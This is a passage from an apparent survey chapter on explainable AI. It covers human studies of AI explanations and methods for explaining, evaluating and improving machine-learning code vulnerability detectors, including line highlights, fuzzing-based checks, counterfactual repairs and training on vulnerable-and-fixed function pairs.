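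The user's knowledge probably matters too. Noticing that a feature has the wrong score requires knowing roughly what the score should be, while anyone can notice that the AI was wrong twice. This fits Wang and Yin's results and those of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which heatmaps improved experts' performance in inspection tasks. Cau and Spano's participants, by contrast, rated their experience with loan approval at 1.8 out of 5.

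Chen, Liao and colleagues looked for direct evidence that similar cases help people who know little. The five participants who were least accurate on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when shown similar cases. This is weak evidence, because people picked for low scores tend to do better the next time even without help.

The type of data explains less of the difference in results. Showing people similar cases helped about equally with tables of personal details and with biographies, and the loan and reoffending studies also used tables. When shown similar cases, people more often discovered clues they had overlooked in biographies than in tables, which already listed every feature.

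### When following the AI pays

The same explanation can look helpful with one AI and useless with another, because people can become more accurate just by following an accurate AI more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that most earlier studies reporting a benefit had used an AI that was much more accurate than people. They designed their own study so that people and the AI were about equally accurate, which gave the two together a chance to beat either alone. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of saliency-map studies, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the features of the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

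### Explanations that people skim

Explanations can't improve people's decisions if nobody reads them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would drop out. Participants answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's suggestion, with or without feature scores. In one round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction.

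That figure probably understates how much people read, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. But people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of cases. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's 73%. They could get most of the benefit from the label alone, so they had little reason to study the explanation.

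### Learning from feedback

Telling people the right answer after each decision is another way to show them where an AI makes mistakes. Most experiments don't do this, and a recent meta-analysis suggests such feedback may matter.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people assisted by AI with whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Across 74 studies, the combination was worse on average, and explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, then divided the same studies by whether participants received feedback. The effect sizes below are positive if the combination beat the better of the two:

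| Studies with explanations | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Haag's figures measure the gain over no help or over the label alone, so they can't be compared with these. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

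The data suggest this but can't establish it. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none randomly assigned it, so those 10 may have differed from the rest in other ways. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes 0. There is stronger evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with poor results, although showing the label alone might have led to equally poor results in those studies.

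A little feedback may not be enough to stop people from following an AI when it is wrong. Cau and Spano's participants received feedback on eight practice loans and still followed most of the AI's wrong labels afterwards. Outside the laboratory, feedback can be slow or incomplete. A lender can find out whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have.

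## Checking highlighted code in vulnerability detectors

A programmer can often check whether a vulnerability alert was correct by running the code or looking at the later fix. This makes code a better test of explanations than photographs. A buffer overflow happens at a particular line, so researchers can check whether an explanation marks that line, whereas nobody knows exactly which pixels should matter for "zebra".

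### From code to highlighted lines

Unlike the toy detector, a real one has to start from text such as this:

```
1  void save(int sock) {
2      char user[32], file[64];
3      char *u = read_field(sock);
4      char *f = read_field(sock);
5      strcpy(user, u);
6      strcpy(file, f);
7      store(user, file);
8  }
```

Here `read_field` fetches data from a network connection, and `strcpy` copies text without checking its length. For the toy detector, lines 3 and 4 make *e* = 1, line 5 makes *a* = 1 and line 6 makes *b* = 1.

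Sequence-based detectors split code into a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words and symbols. For example, `read_field` might become `read`, `_` and `field`. The detector turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists to a neural network. Many of these networks accept at most 512 tokens and ignore the rest of the function.

Graph-based detectors use a code graph, whose nodes are pieces of the program such as calls or variables. A common type, the code property graph, has edges for grammar (the call on line 5 contains `u`), order of execution (line 5 follows line 4) and dependence (line 5 uses the value from line 3). A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using its neighbours' numbers, so information about the outside data on line 3 can reach the node for the copy on line 5. Detectors of either kind can also start from a slice, which contains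 the statements connected to a risky operation, sometimes from several functions.

LIME and SHAP can score tokens directly, while gradient methods score the numbers that represent each token. To score whole lines, *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2026) adds up the scores on each line and rescales the totals to between 0 and 1. A long line can therefore rank highest because it has many small scores.

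Graphs need an extra step because some nodes cover many lines. The node for the whole of `save` covers all eight lines. In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023) divide each node's score by the number of lines it covers before adding it to those lines. They then highlight the ten highest-scoring lines.

### What an analyst needs to see

An analyst who receives an alert about `save` has to find the faulty lines (5 and 6) and trace how an attacker's data reach them from lines 3 and 4 through `u` and `f`. The analyst also needs a reason to believe or dismiss the alert. If `read_field` never returns more than 31 characters, both copies are safe, but no highlight within `save` can show this because the limit is in another function. If a check is missing, a highlight can mark only the copy that the check should have protected.

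Many real faults have several plausible locations. Ganz and colleagues give an example from Libxml2, a library for reading XML files. One function counts the characters in a text, and another uses the count to reserve memory. If the text is long enough, the counter overflows on line 6 and the size on line 23 becomes negative. The program then reserves too little memory on line 26 and crashes on line 31. The maintainers fixed this by adding a check after line 23, but they could have changed the counter instead.

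Three explanation methods marked different lines for the same alert from a detector. SmoothGrad marked lines 6 and 8, Grad-CAM marked lines 23 and 32, and GNNExplainer, which looks for graph edges that preserve the output, marked line 26. Lines 8 and 32 were misleading. Flawfinder, an older tool that searches for risky function names, marked the exact line of the crash, but its message identified the wrong variable as the cause.

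### More reports than repairs

By late 2026, language models had made software flaws much easier to find. According to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, the models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic had used its own models to find more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

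VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical count by a security firm, found 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in early November, with 217 marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the true number of repairs is higher, because the ledger leaves out flaws that partner companies found and quietly repaired in their own software. Models are also worse at repairing flaws than at reporting them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (2026) asked two leading models to repair six serious vulnerabilities, and the patches often closed only some of the routes to the flaw.

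Reviewers' time is now the scarce resource, so a good explanation is one that shortens their check of a report. Projects can sign up through Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* to receive reports from the models without human review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports by November, according to VulnCheck. They had confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

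Language models can also write out the reason for an alert, which a highlight leaves the analyst to work out. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers rated 97.6% and 99.5% of GPT-5.4's 210 explanations fully correct, compared with 58% and 66% for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B. GPT-5.4's explanations covered only 30 functions, however. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found that models that were worse at detection also made more mistakes in their explanations, so a false alert may well come with a fluent but false justification.

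An analyst can check the claims in such a text against the code, even though the text may not reflect what the model computed. Researchers have checked highlights in the same way. The detectors they tested were small, specialized classifiers, so the figures below don't apply to the language models of late 2026.

### Steering a fuzzer towards the marked lines

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. A directed fuzzer favours inputs that bring the program closer to chosen lines. Ganz and colleagues used one to check highlights:

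1. Run the detector and let an explanation method mark ten lines in each flagged function.
2. Steer the fuzzer towards those lines for an hour.
3. Run each crashing input again in a debugger, and record which marked lines the program executes and how soon afterwards it crashes.

The evaluation used 65 old, vulnerable versions of Libxml2, 69 of Libming and 8 of Giflib, three programs that were not in the detectors' training data. The baseline for comparison was random lines within functions known to be faulty, which gave the random highlights an advantage. VulDeeLocator and LineVul are detectors with built-in highlighting.

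| Source of the highlight | Marked lines executed before a crash | Seconds from marked line to crash |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 |
| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.3% | 0.097 |
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 |

The program reached the lines GNNExplainer highlighted before crashing almost twice as often as it reached random lines, but it still never reached about 85% of the highlighted lines.

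The highlights also saved time. With SmoothGrad's lines as targets, the fuzzer reproduced six known crashes about two to five times as fast as an undirected fuzzer. It reproduced a seventh in three and a half hours, while the undirected fuzzer could not in 24 hours. But random lines in the right function might have saved time too, since on Libxml2 they guided the fuzzer about as well as most of the explanation methods.

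A crash is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which lines matter. However, a fuzzer can't confirm flaws that cause no crash or that lie in code it never reaches. A program can also execute a highlighted line before a crash that the line didn't cause.

The usual deletion test gave a different ranking. In the Libxml2 example, deleting lines 6 and 8, which SmoothGrad highlighted, made the detector stop flagging the code, while deleting line 26, which GNNExplainer highlighted, did not. Ganz and colleagues conclude that the deletion test is a poor way to choose an explanation method. They are right for an analyst looking for the fault, but the deletion test measures faithfulness to the detector. If the detector relies on irrelevant lines, a faithful explanation will highlight those lines and do badly with the fuzzer.

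### Ten techniques against known faulty lines

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, compared ten explanation techniques, five for graphs and five for tokens, across seven detectors. They used two collections of code, one of test programs and one of real vulnerable functions with their repairs, and kept only functions that the detector had correctly flagged. They then measured how much of the faulty code each highlight covered:

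coverage = |marked ∩ faulty| / |faulty|.

"Faulty" meant either the lines that trigger the flaw or the lines that the repair changed. The table shows results for the repaired lines with one detector, SySeVR, when each technique marked seven tokens. The "drop" is how much the detector's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell after Cheng and colleagues altered those tokens.

| Technique | Drop, test programs | Coverage, test programs | Drop, real code | Coverage, real code |
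|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 21% | 0.22 | 3% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 24% | 0.14 | 5% |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 15% | 0.01 | 3% |
| Best possible | – | 86% | – | 28% |

The best possible coverage is below 100% because seven tokens often can't cover a whole repair. On real code, LIME's tokens influenced the detector far more than random tokens did, but they covered no more of the code that needed repair.

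Among the techniques for graphs, Grad-CAM covered about 80% of the triggering lines for one detector, but the other four usually did worse than random highlights. Some apparent misses on real code may be errors in the data. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work that found error rates of 20% to 71% in the labels of real-world vulnerability datasets.

### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues reduce the comparison to a single number, Detection Alignment. If r is a line's rescaled score, and g is 1 for a faulty line and 0 for any other, then

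DA = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g), summed over all lines.

A value of 1 means the highlight covers all the faulty lines and nothing else. Vulnerable functions that the detector misses count as 0.

They trained three detectors on each of three datasets and tested them on BigVul, the collection of real functions that Cheng and colleagues had used. They scored the lines of code with four methods, including integrated gradients. Alignment never exceeded 0.14, and it was only 0.08 to 0.12 for the most accurate detector, which had an F1 of 0.93 (a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed flaws and false alarms).

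In one function, the fault was a call to `strcpy`, but the code with the detector's highest scores included a nearby call to `memcpy`, another copying routine. In the detector's training data, `memcpy` appeared in 766 of 10,018 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. This is plausible, but the counts would be more convincing alongside those for safe functions, where `memcpy` may be just as common.

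They conclude that lines that aren't vulnerable drive most of the predictions. However, low alignment alone doesn't prove this, as the toy detector shows. It labels every input correctly. Suppose we assign its feature scores to the lines of `save`, splitting the score for *e* between lines 3 and 4:

| Attribution method | Lines 3 and 4, rescaled | Lines 5 and 6, rescaled | Detection Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
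| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley, baseline (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A perfect detector can have any of these three alignments, depending on the attribution method and baseline. The middle row scores lower because it shows where the outside data come in, which the analyst needs to know.

Truncation may also have lowered the published figures. About 40% of the vulnerable test functions were too long for the detectors, so some faulty lines may have been cut from the input. Pintore and colleagues also give no figure for random highlights, so it's hard to tell how far 0.12 is from chance. Still, saturation can't easily explain the low figures, because integrated gradients largely avoids saturation and scored just as low.

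### Comparing types of weakness

Researchers can also check attributions against experts' knowledge of how weaknesses are related. MITRE's catalogue groups similar types of weakness together, and a 2024 study tested whether a classifier's attributions would group them the same way. The classifier sorted Java and C/C++ code into 20 types of weakness. The researchers hid each of 40 syntactic constructs, such as loops, declarations and function arguments, and used SHAP and a second attribution method to score the effect on each type. They then averaged the two scores to rank the constructs for each type, and treated two types as similar if their rankings were similar.

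For about 78% of the types, the most similar type was also a close relative in the catalogue. For 89%, at least one relative was among the five most similar. If the ranking were random, a type with one relative among the 19 others would have it in the top five 26% of the time. However, one weakness in the handling of file paths had two close relatives, and while one ranked first, the other ranked 14th.

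These rankings may help a developer understand why a classifier confuses two vulnerability types, but an analyst can't use them to find the line to repair, because names, statements and parameters ranked high for most types and appear in nearly every function. Some of the agreement may come from the datasets, since the C/C++ collection had no types in common with the Java ones, and code from one source tends to look alike.

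### Wrong explanation or wrong detector

When the highlighted code doesn't include the vulnerability, the explanation may misrepresent the detector, or the detector may have learned to rely on something else. Researchers can test the second possibility without an explanation by changing the code and checking whether the detector's label changes.

Cheng and colleagues did this with 100 vulnerable test programs for each of six types of weakness, repairing them by hand in ways that the training data did not contain. For example, they shortened the copy where the usual repair enlarged the buffer that a program copied from. The detectors recognized only 10% to 32% of these repairs as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the usual repairs. One detector also changed its answers when the researchers merely renumbered the placeholder names of variables. These failures involved no explanation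 method, so the detectors were at fault.

They also made small random changes to vulnerable code. Of the changes that flipped a detector's label, between 43% and 90% touched neither the triggering lines nor the repaired ones. This is weaker evidence, because most of a function lies outside those lines, so most random changes will land there.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the explanation methods the same but retrained some of the detectors on pairs of vulnerable and safe functions that differed almost only in the repaired lines. For the detector ReVeal, Grad-CAM's coverage of those lines rose from 40% to 68%. For a token-based detector, SHAP's coverage rose from 21% to 34%. Part of the earlier failure must therefore have come from what the detectors had learned. But for ReVeal, GNNExplainer's coverage stayed about the same and PGExplainer's fell from 65% to 50%. If ReVeal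 had come to rely more on the repaired lines, as Grad-CAM's result suggests, these two methods failed to reflect it, so the explanation methods probably contributed to the earlier failure too.

Neither cause explains the gradient's score of 0 for the toy detector. The detector and the derivatives are both correct, but the derivatives measure the effect of a tiny change, and the analyst wants to know what to repair.

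### Finding faults in the training data

A faithful highlight on the wrong lines is of little use to an analyst, but it can show a developer what the detector has learned by mistake. Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025), in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, applied a version of integrated gradients to LineVul. They found that in 43% of cases LineVul had correctly flagged a function because of biases in the dataset rather than the vulnerable lines. Removing those biases raised its F1 from 92% to 96%. The attribution scores also drew their attention to the 512-token limit, and switching to a network that accepts longer functions raised F1 from 92% to 94%.

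A developer can remove only the biases that somebody recognizes. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) tries to make recognizing them more systematic with a taxonomy of genuine and spurious code features and a tool that alters code to expose a detector's weaknesses.

A higher F1 on one dataset also doesn't show that the detector now recognizes vulnerabilities in general. In Pintore and colleagues' tests, the detectors they had trained on a different dataset, Devign, had an F1 of only 0.10 to 0.13 on BigVul. A more demanding test of a cleaned-up detector would be to give it hand-made repairs like Cheng and colleagues' and count how many it classifies as safe.

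## Counterfactuals, exemplars and concepts in security analysis

A highlight shows a programmer where to look but not how to fix the code. A counterfactual for code is an edited function that the detector labels safe, so it can also serve as a proposed repair. Wijekoon and Wiratunga (2023), in *A user-centred evaluation of DisCERN*, built a tool that makes such edits from existing code and compared its output with LIME highlights.

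### Borrowing a repair from similar code

DisCERN starts from the nearest unlike neighbour, here the most similar training function with the label "safe", and copies parts of it into the flagged function until the label changes:

1. Turn every function into a list of 768 numbers with CodeBERT, a network pretrained on code, and pick the safe function whose list is most similar to the flagged function's.
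2. Use LIME to rank the flagged function's tokens by how much they contribute to the label "vulnerable".
3. Take the top token, find the statements that contain it, and align them with the neighbour's code to see where the two differ.
4. Of the passages that differ, choose the one most similar to its counterpart in the neighbour, and replace it with that counterpart.
5. Run the detector again. If it still flags the function, repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next token.

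The programmer then sees the code with added and removed lines marked, as in the tools that compare two versions of a file.

For the function `save` from the previous section, the result depends on the neighbour. LIME gave *e* the highest score in both of its versions for the toy detector, so DisCERN would start with `read_field`. If the neighbour uses fixed text instead of network data, DisCERN would replace lines 3 and 4. That clears the flag, but the function no longer saves what the user sent. If the neighbour also calls `read_field` but checks both lengths, lines 3 and 4 already match, and DisCERN moves on to the copies:

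```
- strcpy(user, u);
+ if (strlen(u) < sizeof(user)) strcpy(user, u);
- strcpy(file, f);
+ if (strlen(f) < sizeof(file)) strcpy(file, f);
```

The toy detector now returns 0, and neither copy can overflow. But if the user name is too long, the program skips the copy, and line 7 stores whatever the memory already contained. The neighbour may handle this case in another line, which DisCERN left out because the detector's output changed without it.

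Wijekoon and Wiratunga tested DisCERN on flawed programs from a collection maintained by NIST, the US standards institute:

| Language | Flagged functions with a counterfactual | Average statements in the function | Average statements changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 96.5% | 44.6 | 13.9 |
| C | 85.5% | 24.8 | 8.4 |
| C# | 97.6% | 27.7 | 13.2 |

These success rates measure only how often the label changed. The detector only counted words, so it could not detect whether a repair was in the right place. When Wijekoon and Wiratunga read some of the counterfactuals, they found one that no longer treated a variable as an array, which broke the function.

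The collection may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Its files often contain both a flawed function and its correction, and Wijekoon and Wiratunga separated these before dividing the data into training and test sets. They do not mention keeping each pair together. If they did not, the training data would often have included the correction for a test function, and DisCERN could have copied it, whereas a developer with a newly discovered flaw has no such correction to retrieve.

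### Programmers' opinions of the repairs

For the user study, Wijekoon and Wiratunga recruited people whose profiles on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, listed IT work in the software industry. Seventy-eight people saw DisCERN's counterfactuals and 68 saw LIME highlights. Everyone judged the same three pieces of Java code, which were 11, 33 and 21 lines long. All three contained an integer underflow, in which a subtraction gives a result below the smallest number the variable can hold.

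Participants first said whether the code was vulnerable and which lines they would change. They then saw the explanation, named the lines again and rated the explanation. The table counts answers, three from each person:

| The explanation helped | Counterfactuals | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| to detect the flaw | 66.7% of 234 | 62.7% of 204 |
| to find the lines to correct | 66.2% of 234 | 63.2% of 204 |

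Even if all these answers were independent, the differences of 4 and 3 points would have margins of error of about 9 points. Wijekoon and Wiratunga call several of their results significant, but they report no statistical test. They also conclude that counterfactuals reduced cognitive load in complex code. They infer this from the higher ratings for counterfactuals on the two longer pieces of code, and never asked participants how demanding the task was.

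Counterfactuals guided participants closer to the lines that needed changing. But the display marked those lines and showed their replacements, so participants could identify those lines without understanding the flaw. A better test would have given participants a new function with the same flaw and no explanation.

Many participants may have known little about vulnerabilities. Before they saw an explanation, only 36.6% of the lines the counterfactual group named were correct, and 30.0% of those the LIME group named. Wijekoon and Wiratunga classed an answer as "knowledgeable" if the person said the code was vulnerable. Since all the code was vulnerable, anyone who tends to answer "yes" would be classed as knowledgeable, and would probably also say that the explanation had helped. Wijekoon and Wiratunga rejected 18% of submissions from the counterfactual group and 34% from the LIME group for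 missing answers, which may have made the groups less comparable.

The study included no false alarms and no group that saw only the label, so it can't show whether a proposed repair helps programmers reject a false alarm or leads them to accept it because the new code looks tidy. Researchers could test this by including some false alarms on safe functions and some faulty repairs, and counting how often participants accept them.

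### A changed label is not a repaired program

A counterfactual can fail as a repair even if it leaves the rest of the function intact, because the detector may not recognize safe code. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, tested whether detectors score a function lower after developers repair it, using 564 before-and-after pairs from the PrimeVul dataset. Their measure, PairRank, is the percentage of pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher score, and guessing would give 50%.

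All four standard detectors did worse than guessing, with PairRanks between 41.9% and 45.6%. In one example, developers had added missing length checks to a function that reads ZIP files. A detector built on CodeBERT flagged the repaired version but not the vulnerable one. When Bian and colleagues instead inserted comments of the same length into the vulnerable version, the detector flagged that too.

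This suggests that the detector uses length as a shortcut. Vulnerable functions made up 0.27% of the shortest group in the training data and 9.38% of the longest, and most repairs make a function longer. The shortcut works well in ordinary tests, where a rule that uses only length ranks a random vulnerable function above a random safe one 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the CodeBERT detector.

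To test this explanation, Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer and added comments to the vulnerable version. PairRank for the four detectors rose from 12–28% to 49–83% when the two versions were equally long, and to 59–91% when the vulnerable version was longer.

PairRank also depends on the kind of padding. At equal length, the CodeBERT detector's PairRank was 83% with real comments from other functions, 51% with comments written by a language model and 28% with rows of hyphens. Length clearly affects the scores, but the experiment can't measure exactly how much of the reversal is due to length.

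Even a correctly computed counterfactual for such a detector could be dangerous to follow. If the detector flags the repaired ZIP function, the smallest edit that clears the flag might be to delete the new length checks. That edit would accurately reflect how the detector behaves, but a programmer who applied it would restore the flaw.

### Training on pairs

One remedy is to train detectors on pairs like these, as Cheng and colleagues did when they tested highlights. Bian and colleagues found evidence for this in another dataset, BigVul, where the training data included repaired versions, labelled safe, of 98% of the vulnerable functions. The CodeBERT detector had a PairRank of 60.2% when trained on this data and 47.8% when retrained without the repaired versions.

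Their own method, CFVul, also trains on the order of the two scores. If s₁ is the score of the vulnerable version and s₂ the score of the repaired one, before conversion to probabilities, each pair adds

log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

to the training error. This term is large when the repaired version scores higher. CFVul also reads the whole function, however long, and averages its output over a fixed set of lengths. It reached a PairRank of 59.4% on PrimeVul, so it still ordered about two pairs in five wrongly. Giving the extra term more weight raised PairRank to 64.3% but made the detector worse at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones in general.

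Egea, Halder and Dutta, in *VISION*, report far better results from training on counterfactual pairs. They took 13,778 PrimeVul functions labelled for one type of weakness, improper input validation, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini make a small change to each that should reverse its label. In one pair, the safe original passes a fixed value to a command, and the altered version passes unchecked user input. They then trained a graph-based detector on different mixtures and tested it on pairs it had not seen:

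| Training data | Functions labelled correctly | Pairs with both labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 51.8% | 4.5% |
| Half originals, half rewritten | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Rewritten only | 79.9% | 41.5% |

The training data for the detector trained only on originals included just a few hundred different vulnerable functions, and that detector labelled nearly everything safe. Part of the improvement therefore comes from having more vulnerable examples, whether or not they formed pairs.

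A more serious problem with the test is that GPT-4o-mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions in the full dataset, so the rewritten version is the vulnerable one in 97% of pairs. If the test set has the same mixture, a detector could get about 97% of pairs right by recognizing the language model's style. Egea and colleagues repeated the rarer kinds of example during training to balance the data, which may discourage this shortcut. Their test can't rule it out, but a test on real repairs like those of Bian and colleagues could.

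VISION also compares explanations before and after this training. In one vulnerable function, the explanation for the detector trained on the original functions centred on `EPERM`, a standard error code unrelated to the flaw. With the mixed training data, it centred on the array and the unchecked index. Successful training should produce this shift, but this is only one example. Egea and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of weakness and that some rewritten functions may be unrealistic.

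### Past repairs as exemplars

Pairs of functions from before and after a repair could also serve as explanations. DisCERN finds a similar safe function but shows the programmer only the parts it copies from that function. A programmer who saw the whole function might notice how it handles a user name that is too long. Wijekoon and Wiratunga did not test the whole function as an explanation.

Wijekoon and Wiratunga describe repair tools that learn from examples. These tools compare vulnerable functions with their corrected versions, group similar edits and save each group as a template for new code. The templates need further processing, such as changing variable names to match the new function, and they point out that this processing does not transfer easily between languages or types of flaw.

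An exemplar would avoid that difficulty. If a tool showed a similar function with the same flaw, before and after its repair, the programmer could adapt the change. The pair would also show that a person had judged the change necessary, which a computed counterfactual does not. As with any exemplar, the programmer would still have to judge whether the two functions share a flaw or only look alike.

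### Cutting links in a code graph

Counterfactuals can also help a programmer find a flaw without proposing new code. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CFExplainer for detectors that use code graphs. CFExplainer looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the label from "vulnerable" to "safe".

A graph may have too many sets of edges to try them all. CFExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, so that it can weaken edges gradually:

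Ã = A ⊙ σ(M).

A is a table with a 1 wherever the graph has an edge, M holds one adjustable number per possible edge, σ converts each number to a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The program adjusts M to change the label while removing as little as possible.

Chu and colleagues illustrate the method with a flaw in FFmpeg, a program for processing video. The code reads a chunk size from a web server's response and, without checking whether it is negative, uses it to calculate how much to write. The write then overflows. An explanation based on finding the part of the graph that preserves the label mainly marks the write. CFExplainer's counterfactual removes just the edge from the chunk size to the calculation, which shows the programmer the value that needs a check.

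For `save`, a graph-based detector that followed the toy rule would need two cuts, from line 3 to line 5 and from line 4 to line 6. After only one cut, outside data would still reach an unchecked copy. The programmer would learn that two paths need securing.

But removing an edge is not an edit that a programmer can make. The repaired FFmpeg code must still use the chunk size after checking it, so the edge remains in its graph. Like activations with an erased concept, the altered graph may not correspond to any sensible program.

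The smallest set of edges may also leave out code that the programmer needs to understand the flaw. *Coca* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines two searches, one for statements sufficient to keep the label and one for statements necessary to it. Alone, the first can return many harmless statements, and the second can miss much of the flaw. Coca also trains the detector to give the same output after harmless edits, such as renaming a variable, because explanations of a fragile detector may reveal only accidental patterns.

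### What engineers asked for

Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, asked three engineers at Facebook for their views before they settled on a design. The engineers were experts in the tasks of three models that review code changes. One model predicts whether a change will slow a program down, another whether its test plan needs a screenshot, and the third, which is closest to security, whether it may spread untrusted data. Each engineer discussed about ten predictions, and their comments led to several requirements:

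- The edited code should look like something a programmer might write.
- The explanation should suggest something the engineer can do.
- If the edit renames something, it should do so everywhere.
- Several edits should be close together, because engineers found scattered ones confusing.

To produce natural code, Cito and colleagues hide a few tokens and let a language model fill the gaps with likely alternatives. They keep the versions that change the classifier's prediction. In one example, the classifier no longer predicts a slowdown if the programmer calls `genSimple` instead of `genHandle`. The engineer can look at that call and ignore the rest of the change.

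Their definition also requires the correct answer to differ between the two versions, not only the model's prediction. This rules out adversarial examples in principle, but a counterfactual can look like natural code without meeting the requirement. In their example for untrusted data, the counterfactual showed that the model had relied on the variable name `content`, but renaming a variable doesn't make its data trustworthy. The explanation is still valuable because it gives an engineer a good reason to doubt the prediction.

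In a later study, three engineers and research scientists at Facebook used the explanations to tell correct predictions from false alarms in 86% of cases, and found them useful in 83%. This task is closer to an analyst's real work than Wijekoon and Wiratunga's ratings are. But three people are too few to show how well other engineers would do, and because the study didn't test the same predictions without explanations, we can't attribute the 86% to the counterfactuals.

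### Testing named weaknesses

Security has a ready-made vocabulary of concepts in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* presents VIPer, a tool that uses ten of these weaknesses to test whether a detector responds to the concept it is supposed to detect. One of them, an incorrectly calculated buffer size, is present when a program writes n bytes into a buffer of length L and L < n. VIPer makes two kinds of edit:

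- **Edits that keep the weakness** make the buffer one byte shorter or the write one byte longer. The label should stay the same.
- **Edits that remove it** make the two lengths equal. The label should change to "safe".

*Are We Learning the Right Features?* applied such edits to five detectors. On average, only about 2% of the edits that kept a weakness changed the label, but about 84% of the edits that removed a weakness left the label at "vulnerable". For buffer sizes, both results could occur because a detector ignores numbers. These edits change only a number, so such a detector would keep its label whether or not the edit removed the weakness.

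Unlike TCAV, VIPer measures the effect of removing a concept from the input, and it needs no example images or directions in the activations. Its results are harder to interpret when a function has more than one flaw, because the label may rightly stay the same after one is removed. For example, repairing one copy in `save` should leave the toy detector's label at "vulnerable", but a test that requires every repair to change the label would count this as a mistake. The researchers checked the edits by hand in 363 of 6,525 files, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

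VIPer also adds code that should make no difference, such as an empty print statement or a condition that can never be true. These additions reduced the recall of graph-based detectors, the share of vulnerable functions they find, by up to 29%. Renaming variables and functions reduced the precision of LineVul, the share of its alerts that are correct, by over 67%. The precision of SySeVR, which replaces names with neutral placeholders before it processes the code, fell by only 6.7%.

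Concepts can also be part of a detector's input. VulnLens, the system in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, uses a language model to describe each function from seven angles, including data flow, memory access and arithmetic. The descriptions must not state whether the function is vulnerable. A separate classifier then predicts this from the code and the descriptions together.

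This format can state that something is missing, which is hard to show by highlighting. For one flawed function, the description of memory access states that no visible check keeps an index within the bounds of its array. GPT-5.4 had called the function safe when given only the code, while VulnLens flagged it.

| Input to the classifier | F1 on 526 functions |
|---|---|
| Code and descriptions | 77.2% |
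| Code only | 69.9% |
| Training with descriptions of other functions | 66.8% |

The last row shows that the descriptions have to match the code, so the gain doesn't come merely from longer input. But they don't have to be very accurate. F1 fell by only 0.8 points when the weaker DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B wrote them, although reviewers had found far more errors in its text. The classifier can apparently use a description that mentions the relevant operation but gets a detail wrong, though the same error could send an analyst to the wrong line.

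These results show that the descriptions improve a detector, but not that they help people or faithfully explain the detector's decisions. VulnLens passes the code to the final classifier along with the descriptions, so unlike a strict concept bottleneck, it can base its label on something that no description mentions. The study in which people judged phishing emails with a concept bottleneck is better evidence about users, although its participants were not security analysts.

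### Counterfactuals for network attacks

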